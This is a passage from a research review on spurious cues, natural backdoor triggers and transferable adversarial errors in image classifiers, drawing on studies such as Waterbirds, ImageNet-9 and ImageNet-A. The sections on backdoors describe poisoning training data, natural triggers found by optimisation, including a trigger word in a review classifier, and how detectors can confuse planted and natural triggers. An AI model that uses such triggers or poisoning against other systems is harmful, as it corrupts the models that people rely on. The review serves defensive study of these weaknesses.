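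The centre pixels have the same average in both classes, so the class-average attack's δ contains no trace of the two-pixel pattern that the quadratic model depends on. Someone who audited this dataset by comparing averages would miss that weakness.

### Label-linked directions in ImageNet

An analyst could find the two-pixel pattern by checking products of pixels as well as averages, but a 784-pixel image of a digit contains 306,936 pairs of pixels. Even if no pair had a real connection to the label, about 307 would pass a test that lets through one coincidence in a thousand. The problem is much worse for colour photographs in 1,000 classes. A search of such data needs some control for chance, such as shuffling the labels at random and seeing how strong the links appear when none of them are real.

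In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to remove random correlations, and then tested how the remaining signals affected models' predictions. Earlier researchers had found single perturbations that cause errors on many images and transfer across architectures, generally by optimising against a model. Mandal and colleagues asked whether the source dataset's statistics could provide a direction that makes models wrongly predict a chosen label, without optimising against a victim or surrogate model.

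They say that their signals change predictions in a predictable way, are more targeted than generic image corruptions, and transfer across architectures. The comparison with generic corruptions matters, as targeted transfer does, because a general loss of image quality would not push different models towards one particular label.

The size of the effect is less clear. The abstract gives no figures, and "alter model predictions" could mean that the signals change the models' answers or only their scores. DocShare, a document-sharing site, has a summary of the preprint by Mandal and colleagues, though they may not have written it. It says the tests covered both convolutional networks and transformers. It also says the signals caused more false positives for the target label, changed the ranking of labels, and moved the target into the top few labels "rather than consistent top-1 takeover".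 If the summary is accurate, the signals often leave the model's first choice unchanged.

Suppose a network ranks "sea lion" 40th among 1,000 labels for a photograph of a pug, and the added signal raises it to 4th. The network still answers "pug", so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. However, a search engine that indexes each photograph under its five most likely labels would wrongly index this one under "sea lion". The rise in rank shows that the network responds to the signal, but not that the signal is strong enough to explain the high rates at which optimised attacks transfer between models.

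Mandal and colleagues conclude that dataset structure drives some vulnerabilities. If their result holds up, it is the most direct support for this on a large collection of photographs, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had used digits and app features. But it comes from a July 2026 preprint, and other researchers will need to repeat it. It is also unclear how many of the signals are features of the objects themselves, since a pattern can be strongly linked to the label "zebra" because zebras have stripes.

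### Objects that appear together

Mandal and colleagues compare their signals to backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model, usually by adding poisoned examples to its training data, so that it behaves normally unless the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the attacker might stamp a small coloured square on some training images and label them "bird". A model trained on these images will tend to classify any image with the square as "bird".

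A natural trigger has a similar effect, but it is a pattern that already exists in an unpoisoned dataset. Adding it to an input pushes models trained on that dataset towards a particular label. The term covers both visible cues, such as the backdrop in the portrait example, and non-robust features, such as a faint texture.

Wenger and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, also worked from the data, but for a different purpose. Researchers who study backdoors triggered by real objects need photographs that show the trigger alongside other things, which are slow and expensive to collect. Wenger and colleagues therefore searched existing collections for objects that often appear with objects of other classes. Their candidates included jeans, T-shirts, wigs and plastic bags in ImageNet, and glasses, wheels, chairs and houseplants in Open Images.

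These objects become triggers only after someone changes the labels. For example, a researcher could relabel photographs of chairs that also contain glasses as "houseplant". A model trained on those photographs may answer "houseplant" when glasses appear. With the original labels, glasses might not lead a model to any particular wrong answer. Wenger and colleagues showed that ordinary datasets contain objects that an attacker could easily use as backdoor triggers. This is a weaker finding than showing that a trigger works in a model trained on unaltered data.

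### Triggers found by searching trained models

Most of the evidence for working natural triggers comes from searches of trained models. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 54 models downloaded from trusted sources. They used optimisation to search for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 known types of backdoor attack. They found 315 triggers in total, including at least one in every model.

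One trigger was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of a 224-by-224 image. It caused the image classifier VGG-16 to assign the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A deliberately planted patch that the researchers used for comparison was about five times as large. In a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" caused errors on 90% of the test samples.

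Tao and colleagues require four things of a backdoor, whether planted or not. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the intended wrong label, the same trigger must work on most inputs it is meant for, and a person must still classify the altered input correctly. The person may notice the trigger, so a bright patch counts even though it would exceed many perturbation budgets. Because triggers can exceed these budgets, training a model to resist small perturbations does not reliably remove these weaknesses.

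This definition doesn't refer to the training data. The attacker in the study has the trained model and a few inputs, and the optimisation can use anything the model responds to. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show why it works. "Tomatoes" might work because of how the word appears in the training reviews, some of which may mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, or because of an accident in how the model represents rare words.

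Tao and colleagues conclude that dataset composition is the main cause of these weaknesses, with architecture and learning procedure also contributing. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers used 100 images to build triggers that worked on three ImageNet models, VGG-13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, and then tried them on other models trained on the same dataset. The triggers remained effective, although one type worked slightly less well on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3. The researchers call the dataset an important root cause and suggest that the models learn similar low-level spurious features from it. Like most evidence from transfer, this result does not separate the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture, because the three source networks share a convolutional design as well as their training images.

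The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up the TrojAI programme to detect planted backdoors, which it calls Trojans. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that models often develop vulnerabilities of their own by learning incorrect shortcuts from training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these "Natural Trojans" and say that attackers might be able to exploit them like planted triggers.

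By this account, a patch that fools a model is a natural Trojan only if the model learned the weakness from its data. Finding such a patch doesn't show where the weakness came from. If green patches make a model answer "cow", developers could test whether the data is responsible by retraining the model with photographs of cows on beaches and in barns. If the patches then lose their effect, the original photographs were probably responsible, but if they still work, there must be another cause.

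TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often obtain a model from someone else and can't inspect its training data. The programme's most successful detection method for larger models was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find an input pattern that activates a backdoor. An outsider who has the dataset but not the model would have to rely on methods like those of Tramèr and colleagues or Mandal and colleagues.

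### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

Tao and colleagues found that defences against planted backdoors are less effective against natural triggers. Many of these defences look for poisoned examples as outliers in the training set, and a pattern that was always part of the data may not stand out. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the data.

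Suppose 200 photographs of frogs in a training set have a small yellow square in one corner. An attacker might have added the squares, or an honest photographer's camera might have printed them. The files and labels are identical in both cases, so any detector that examines only the dataset must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one.

A reviewer who objects that real cameras seldom print yellow squares may well be right, but she is using knowledge about cameras that isn't in the dataset. She also relies on outside knowledge of what frogs look like when she notices a cat labelled "frog". Khaddaj and colleagues found that existing defences also depend on assumptions of this sort, which are often unstated.

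An ordinary object can also serve as a trigger, even when nobody has tampered with the training data. "Tennis ball" is one of ImageNet's labels, so pasting a tennis ball into a photograph of a dog is likely to push a classifier towards that label. An attacker can use the ball like a planted patch, even though it is a core feature of its own class.

Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Under that assumption, their detection method has theoretical guarantees, and they report that it also works in practice. The assumption is reasonable when an attacker wants a small number of poisoned examples to control the model's answer, but an ordinary dataset may contain a stronger natural feature. The method could then identify the natural feature and miss the planted one. A developer looking only for sabotage would count that as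 a mistake, although the natural feature might be just as useful to an attacker.

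## How background and colour cues produce the same errors in different models

Researchers rarely know how well a cue in ordinary photographs, such as a tennis ball or a yellow square, predicts the label, so they can't say how much a model should gain from learning it. If they add a cue to the data themselves, at a rate they choose, they can calculate which inputs a classifier should get wrong, whatever algorithm produced it.

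### Red and green digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added a colour cue to MNIST digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. Next they coloured the digits red for label 1 and green for label 0, but gave the wrong colour to 20% of the images in one half of the training data and 10% in the other. They reversed the link in the test images by giving 90% of them the wrong colour.

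A rule that uses only colour is right for 80% of one training group and 90% of the other, or 85% overall if the groups are the same size. A rule that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time, because it can't predict which labels the researchers switched. The table compares these calculated accuracies with the networks' measured ones.

| Classifier | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
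| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network with standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network that sees only greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Using both cues is no more accurate here than using the colour alone, because when the cues disagree, the colour is more often right in the training data. The network probably exceeded 85% because it memorised some of its training images.

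Its 17.1% on the test images suggests that it occasionally let the shape decide. Suppose a classifier follows the shape in a fraction q of the images where shape and colour point to different labels, and the colour in the rest. Its accuracy is then

0.85 − 0.10q on new images like those in training

0.10 + 0.65q on the test images

so 17.1% corresponds to a q of about 0.11. The formulas also give a limit like the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data. Apart from its shape and colour, a digit holds no information about its label. Any classifier that is right for 84% of new images like those in training can therefore follow the shape in at most a tenth of the conflicts, and it will be right for at most 16.5% of the test images. The limit applies whatever the learning algorithm, and all such classifiers will fail mostly on the images with a misleading colour.

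The experiment used only one network design, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes as fully connected, with two hidden layers of equal width. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports averages over ten runs, which don't show whether the runs failed on the same images. Two networks that each misclassify 82.9% of the images must both misclassify at least 65.8% of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would both misclassify 68.7%, so only an overlap larger than that would be evidence of a shared cue.

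Training for accuracy is enough to explain this result, because colour is the more accurate cue here. The explanation doesn't need simplicity bias, which Shah and colleagues observed in networks that preferred a simple feature even when it was less accurate. The example's main limitation is that colour is more accurate only because of the switched labels. Without them, shape would always be right and the most accurate rule would ignore colour.

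### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. They based each label only on the bird, with gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species labelled "waterbird" and all others "landbird", and put 95% of each kind on the matching background.

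The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. The other group sizes follow approximately from the 95% split.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,490 |

A classifier that uses only the background would label 95% of these images correctly but get every bird in the two small groups wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways and recorded each network's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

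| Training | Worst group, training images | Average, test images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the data | 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the data | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The test average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2%. If they are the worst group, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by only half a point. A developer who looked only at the 97.3% average would not notice the problem.

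The first network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have memorised many of the exceptions, because it did much worse on new birds from the worst group. The other two networks had less opportunity to memorise and behaved more like the background rule. However, training that gives the small groups more influence raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy to as much as 91.4%, so ResNet-50 can recognise the birds.

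The Waterbirds result shows that one architecture learns the background, but it does not show that others would fail on the same birds. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In its training data, words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. BERT has a different architecture and made the same type of error, but on different data.

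Researchers still use coloured MNIST and Waterbirds to test new training methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows that a good result on Waterbirds can be fragile. It changes the mix of species within the minority group at test time but keeps the backgrounds just as misleading. PDE, the method with slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original test images, dropped by about 34.7%. High scores on Waterbirds may therefore depend partly on which birds are in its small groups.

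### How few images can teach a cue

A network still relied on the background when its training data included 56 images of waterbirds on land, but far fewer images can be enough to teach a network a new cue.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, either a small shape or random noise spread over many pixels, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how many gained more than 0.1 in predicted probability for that class. With the strongest noise pattern, three training images were enough to raise the count significantly for both classes they tried in each of three datasets, which had 50,000 or 60,000 training images each.

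The difference from Waterbirds probably arises because no other training image contains the planted pattern, so nothing in the data counts against it. In Waterbirds, thousands of images in which the background and the label agree counteract what a model learns from an image of a waterbird on land.

Ordinary test accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the MNIST networks in the experiment, so it did not show which networks relied on the pattern. When the researchers added the pattern to test images of other classes, accuracy fell, and the drop began to grow once training had included 10 to 100 patterned images. Learning does not explain the whole drop, because strong noise also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without the pattern.

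Yang and colleagues repeated the test with real settings, using NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by both object and setting. They removed every training photograph with one setting, such as autumn, then put back ten that all showed the same class of object. In five of nine trials, a ResNet-50 became significantly more likely to predict that class for photographs of other objects in the same setting. Only one in several thousand training photographs was among those ten. A single photograph has sometimes been enough. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier that learned from one picture of Tony Blair on a pink background and then tended to predict his name for other pictures with pink backgrounds.

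They also tried other architectures and optimisation methods, and report that the effect persisted. Different networks trained on the same dataset are therefore likely to pick up the same rare cue. But the count measures each network's response separately, so it doesn't show how many errors two networks share.

### Exchanging the backgrounds of photographs

Planted cues show what networks can learn, but researchers choose how strong those cues are. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the backgrounds already in ImageNet affect classification. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish, insects and vehicles.

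Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object covered, classified about 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the covered area, whose size hints at the size of the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the background images.

They then cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Cutting and pasting can cause errors by itself, so the fair comparison is between a background from another photograph of the same class and one from a random class. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks.

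| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the network trained on all of ImageNet by 6.0 points, less than half the drop from pasting alone. They lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the nine classes by 14.3 points. All ten models tested, five with each kind of training, lost accuracy. The losses ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for models trained on all of ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for those trained on the nine classes.

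Both columns of the table use the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training. The researchers suspected ImageNet's finer classes or its greater size, but neither explained much of the difference. Dividing the nine classes more finely reduced the loss by only 2.3 points. Randomising the backgrounds in the training images raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points, which is good evidence that the networks relied on backgrounds because the training data linked them to the labels.

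Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case from a large search, and most individual backgrounds did much less harm. But the strongest insect background worked as a natural trigger, making a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

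Xiao and colleagues show that many architectures rely on backgrounds, but not that they make the same errors. The average losses can't establish this, because two networks could each lose ten points on different photographs. The published examples with that background come from a single ResNet-50, so an obvious next step would be to try it on other architectures.

They also found that more accurate models were better at classifying images from the background alone but lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. These models had evidently learned more about objects without losing what they had learned about backgrounds.

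*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) again uses cut-out objects and tests several models. As a control, it places each object on plain black, plain white or random noise, which helps separate the effect of losing a helpful background from that of adding a misleading one. Its main finding is that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which apparently means how unrelated the object is to its surroundings. If so, models in 2026 still depend on context.

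### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

A background can also produce a label when the object is missing. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious cue harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues.

They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they split the network's score into components that reflect the main ways the training photographs of that class differ from one another. They then altered a plain grey image to raise one component at a time. For one hummingbird component, the resulting picture showed a bird feeder and no bird. They used an adversarially trained network because a standard one would have produced meaningless noise.

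One person inspected ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 harmful cues in 233 classes. A cue can be harmful even if it appears in a minority of the photographs. For example, a feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one.

The researchers then collected real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. Four networks of different designs all labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". These are shared errors on individual photographs, whereas the ImageNet-9 results are averages.

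Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs partly because all four networks agreed on them. For each cue, they went through the 625 highest-ranked candidates and kept only images that all four networks assigned to the class and that did not show the object. Between 77 and 179 images per cue passed. This selection guarantees complete agreement on the chosen images. The share that passed doesn't measure how often the networks make the same error, because some of the rejected images did show the object. But selection can't explain why so many suitable images existed. If the other three networks had picked labels at random, all three would have matched the first about once in a billion images.

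Some of these errors are also milder than they look. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, and there may be no correct label for an empty feeder, so "hummingbird" is a reasonable guess. The mistake is clearer when a correct label exists, as when the networks answered "hummingbird" for bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes. They also labelled many fountains "fireboat", because jets of water appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats.

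To test other models, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, this time requiring only two of the four networks to be fooled. They measured how often a model gives the class a higher probability on a real example than on a photograph with only the cue. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 means it can't tell the two apart. The table shows scores for two architectures with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

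| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 |

Both networks improved when their training data changed. One likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. But some classes, such as flagpoles and bookshops, remained strongly affected. A CLIP model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures scored 0.912, no better than the ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k.

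A fix developed on one network also helped others. For each cue, the researchers found a direction in another network's last internal layer that correlated with the cue across the training photographs, and stopped it from adding to the network's output for the class. Without any retraining, this raised the score of the network VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907 and left its ImageNet accuracy at 87.1%. Networks of quite different designs therefore seem to represent some of the same cues.

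### Photographs selected because one model failed

Researchers can also find shared errors by collecting photographs that fool one model and testing other models on them, without choosing a cue in advance. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

The researchers downloaded photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and showed them to two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often each confusion could appear, then picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those.

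Models that were not used to select the photographs also did badly on them. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of these classes, and the researchers estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about 2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small (transformer) | 19.0% |
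| DeiT-base (transformer) | 28.2% |

This is a form of transfer in which the surrogate model guides a search through existing, unaltered photographs. An attacker with a large enough collection could do the same and would not have to stay within a perturbation budget.

Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to select the photographs, which partly explains the low scores of similar networks in the table and gave the transformers an advantage. If they had selected with DeiT-base instead, that model would have scored close to zero and ResNet-50 might have done better. The gap between 2.17% and 28.2% therefore doesn't measure how much more reliable DeiT-base is on difficult photographs in general.

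Selecting photographs that one model gets wrong also selects ones that are difficult for any model. Suppose that 10% of photographs are hard, perhaps because the animal is small or half hidden, and that every model fails on 80% of those and 2% of the rest, with failures otherwise unrelated between models. Each model then fails on 9.8% of all photographs, but on 65.7% of the ones that another model gets wrong. Much of the transfer to new models could therefore arise without any misleading cue. Choosing clear images by hand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a photograph can be easy for people and hard for every classifier.

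Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and feeders with hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues also found the link between feeders and hummingbirds. Other failures look less systematic. A classifier labelled different frames of the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The accuracies in the table count all these errors alike, so they don't measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer.

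Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 11.41%. Training it first on a large collection of scenes instead lowered its accuracy to 1.56%. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet, reached 14.59% without the extra data. The change in architecture therefore helped at least as much as ten times as many training images, which differences in data alone can't easily explain. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of architecture, though, because the photographs in ImageNet-A were selected for fooling the original ResNet-50, and any change to that model makes them slightly less likely to fool it.

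The accuracies in the table all come from older models and can't be used to estimate how often vision or multimodal models fail in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs to cause errors in a network that is now many generations old. The photographs are also public, so a newer model with a high score may have been trained on some of them.

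## Whether defending against small perturbations reduces reliance on spurious cues

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that image classifiers given adversarial training, which teaches them to resist small perturbations, often relied on backgrounds more than classifiers with standard training did. Some researchers think spurious cues explain why both small perturbations and backgrounds mislead classifiers. If they are right, adversarial training should also reduce reliance on backgrounds.

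### What an attack costs a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues began with linear regression, which predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of input features. In their setting, the core features plus random noise determine Y. The spurious features correlate with the core features but do not affect Y. The model's weights are θ, and the true weights are θ*, which are zero for every spurious feature.

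An attacker who can change the features by up to ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights. The best attack pushes the prediction further from Y, so an error of size e becomes e + ε‖θ‖_q. Averaging the square of this over Gaussian data gives the adversarial loss:

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

- σ² is the model's average squared error without an attack. It equals (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) plus the variance of the noise. Σ is the table of variances and covariances, which accounts for the fact that correlated features can partly replace one another.
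- ‖θ‖_q depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. For an L2 budget, it is the L2 norm of the weights. For a maximum-norm budget, it is the sum of their absolute values, and for an L1 budget, it is the largest absolute weight.
- c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. c₂ is 1 − c₁², or about 0.36.

With ε = 0, the loss is just σ², which is smallest at the true weights, so the best model ignores the spurious features. When there is an attacker, smaller weights also reduce the loss, and this reduction may outweigh the extra ordinary error they cause. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an equivalent formula for the maximum norm.

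### Two features that agree in training

Suppose Y equals a core feature X1, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and a spurious feature X2 is identical to X1 throughout the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict Y perfectly, so σ is 0 and the loss is ε²‖θ‖_q². The table gives the loss for ε = 0.5. The last column shows the result without an attack if X2 becomes independent of X1.

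| Weights on X1 and X2 | L2 attack | Maximum-norm attack | L1 attack | Correlation broken, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

An L2 attacker uses the whole budget on X1 against the model that relies only on X1, which moves the prediction by 0.5. The attacker has to divide the budget against the model that splits its weight, so each feature moves by only about 0.35. The prediction also moves by about 0.35, and the squared change is 0.125 instead of 0.25. L2 adversarial training therefore favors the split, although standard training favors neither model.

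Splitting the weight doesn't help against a maximum-norm attacker, who can move both features by 0.5 at once. But if X2 is twice X1 in training, a weight of ½ on X2 alone predicts Y perfectly. Moving X2 by 0.5 then changes the prediction by only 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.0625, so maximum-norm training would put all the weight on X2, the spurious feature.

The split model does worse when the correlation breaks. If X2 becomes independent of X1 but keeps the same variance, the model's error is ½(X1 − X2), and its loss, the average squared error, is 0.5. If X2 instead becomes −X1, the two halves cancel, so the model predicts zero and its loss is 1. The split model also loses its advantage under attack. When X2 is independent, an L2 attack raises its loss to about 1.02, while the loss of the model that uses only X1 stays at 0.25.

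Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core features and three spurious features that correlated imperfectly with the core ones. As the perturbation budget grew, L1 and L2 training shifted more weight to the spurious features. Very large L1 budgets pushed all the weights towards the same size. For example, if six out of ten features were spurious, they would carry 60% of the squared weight. Maximum-norm training relied on spurious features only when the researchers increased the scale of those features.

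The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an animal and its background do, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious colour can be part of the object. In this linear setting, standard training with enough data also produces a model that doesn't use spurious features, whereas the Waterbirds networks relied heavily on backgrounds without any adversarial training. The theory therefore predicts the direction of adversarial training's effect, but not how much a real network will rely on backgrounds.

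### Twenty adversarially trained networks

To test the prediction, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with standard versions of both architectures. For each architecture, they used one adversarially trained network for each of five L2 perturbation budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five maximum-norm budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

The ImageNet-9 test measured how much accuracy a network lost when an object's new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The Waterbirds test measured the accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, after retraining only each network's final layer. The table shows how many adversarially trained networks had a larger gap than the standard ones.

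| Benchmark | L2 training | Maximum-norm training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while the ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget, 5, lost 18.9%.

On two other benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the object in each picture or to the rest, and compared how much accuracy fell. As the L2 budget used in training grew, networks became less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere. Maximum-norm training had the same effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. The researchers suggest that, with so many classes, a smaller change can make a background resemble that of another class, so backgrounds offer less protection from an attacker.

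The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on these photographs than standard networks did. As a control, the researchers used ImageNet-C, which blurs or otherwise corrupts the whole picture and so leaves the link between object and background intact. All the networks kept roughly the same share of their accuracy on ImageNet-C.

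The evidence is much stronger for L2 training than for maximum-norm training. Five or six networks out of ten is about what one would expect if maximum-norm training had no consistent effect on reliance on backgrounds. The ten L2 networks come from only two architectures, so they are not ten independent tests, but the gaps also grew almost steadily with the budget. The researchers found similar results for L2 training on six more architectures. However, maximum-norm training sometimes seemed to reduce a wider ResNet-50's reliance on spurious features, which their theory doesn't explain.

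Lower accuracy may account for part of the L2 effect. The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 5 classified 56.13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard network. Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks generally lose more accuracy when a background is misleading. The ImageNet-C control addresses this only partly, since ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which can make them harder to recognise. Comparing each adversarially trained network with a standard network of equal accuracy would better separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

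### Spurious cues that protect a model

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse relationship by adding a spurious cue to the data and measuring whether models became easier to attack. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five of the ten classes red and most in the other five green. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same tints.

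The network's robust accuracy was higher when the tint predicted the class more reliably. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images. A second version, which made images lighter or darker instead of tinting them, gave a similar result.

The size of the tint probably explains this. Each tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, or about 64 of 255 levels. To make a red tint look green, an attacker would have to lower one channel and raise another by that much, far more than the typical budget of 8 levels. The tint narrows the choice from ten classes to five, and a small perturbation can't remove that information.

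The researchers repeated the test with backgrounds, using the adversarially trained networks. They retrained one copy of each network on ImageNet-9 objects with backgrounds from the object's class and another on objects with random backgrounds, then tested each copy on the kind of image it was trained on. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack than without an attack.

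These gains depend on the cue still matching the label at test time. Likewise, the split model in the linear example did better under attack only while X2 agreed with X1. A developer who measures robust accuracy only on images from the same source as the training data could therefore mistake reliance on backgrounds for an improvement.

Yang and colleagues cite related evidence from 2020 that making a network more robust to adversarial examples makes it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. The trigger planted in a backdoor attack, like a strong tint, can be too large for a small perturbation to remove.

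### Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) argue in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* that adversarial examples work because networks learn correlations instead of causes. They say that networks overfit to nuisance factors, such as the position of a handwritten digit or the lighting in a photograph. They describe an attack as an intervention that changes a cause of the image but not its true label, such as moving a digit sideways or adding adversarial noise.

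Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) give a more detailed explanation in *CausalAdv*. They assume that each image has two independent causes: its content, which determines the label, and its style, which does not. Content and style become correlated once the image is known. Suppose an animal looks dark in a photograph, which could be due to dark fur or a shadow. Learning that there was no shadow makes a dark-furred species more likely, even though shadows and species are unrelated in general.

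A network can therefore use style to help predict an image's label. An attacker limited to imperceptible changes can't replace the style of the whole picture, but can change how the style appears to relate to the label. The researchers conclude that adversarial vulnerability arises because networks focus too much on this relation. They note that this fits Ilyas and colleagues' results with relabelled images.

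The argument relies heavily on how it divides the causes of an image into content and style. It holds that perturbations must act on style because they don't change people's judgements. But if everything a small perturbation can change counts as style, any network fooled by one relies on style by definition. The argument also assumes that style is independent of content, so its model doesn't describe the portrait example, in which the backdrop and the label usually go together.

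Their defence made networks more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they acknowledge that it resembles existing forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds in the tests by Moayeri and colleagues, so the defence's success doesn't show that the networks relied less on visible spurious cues.

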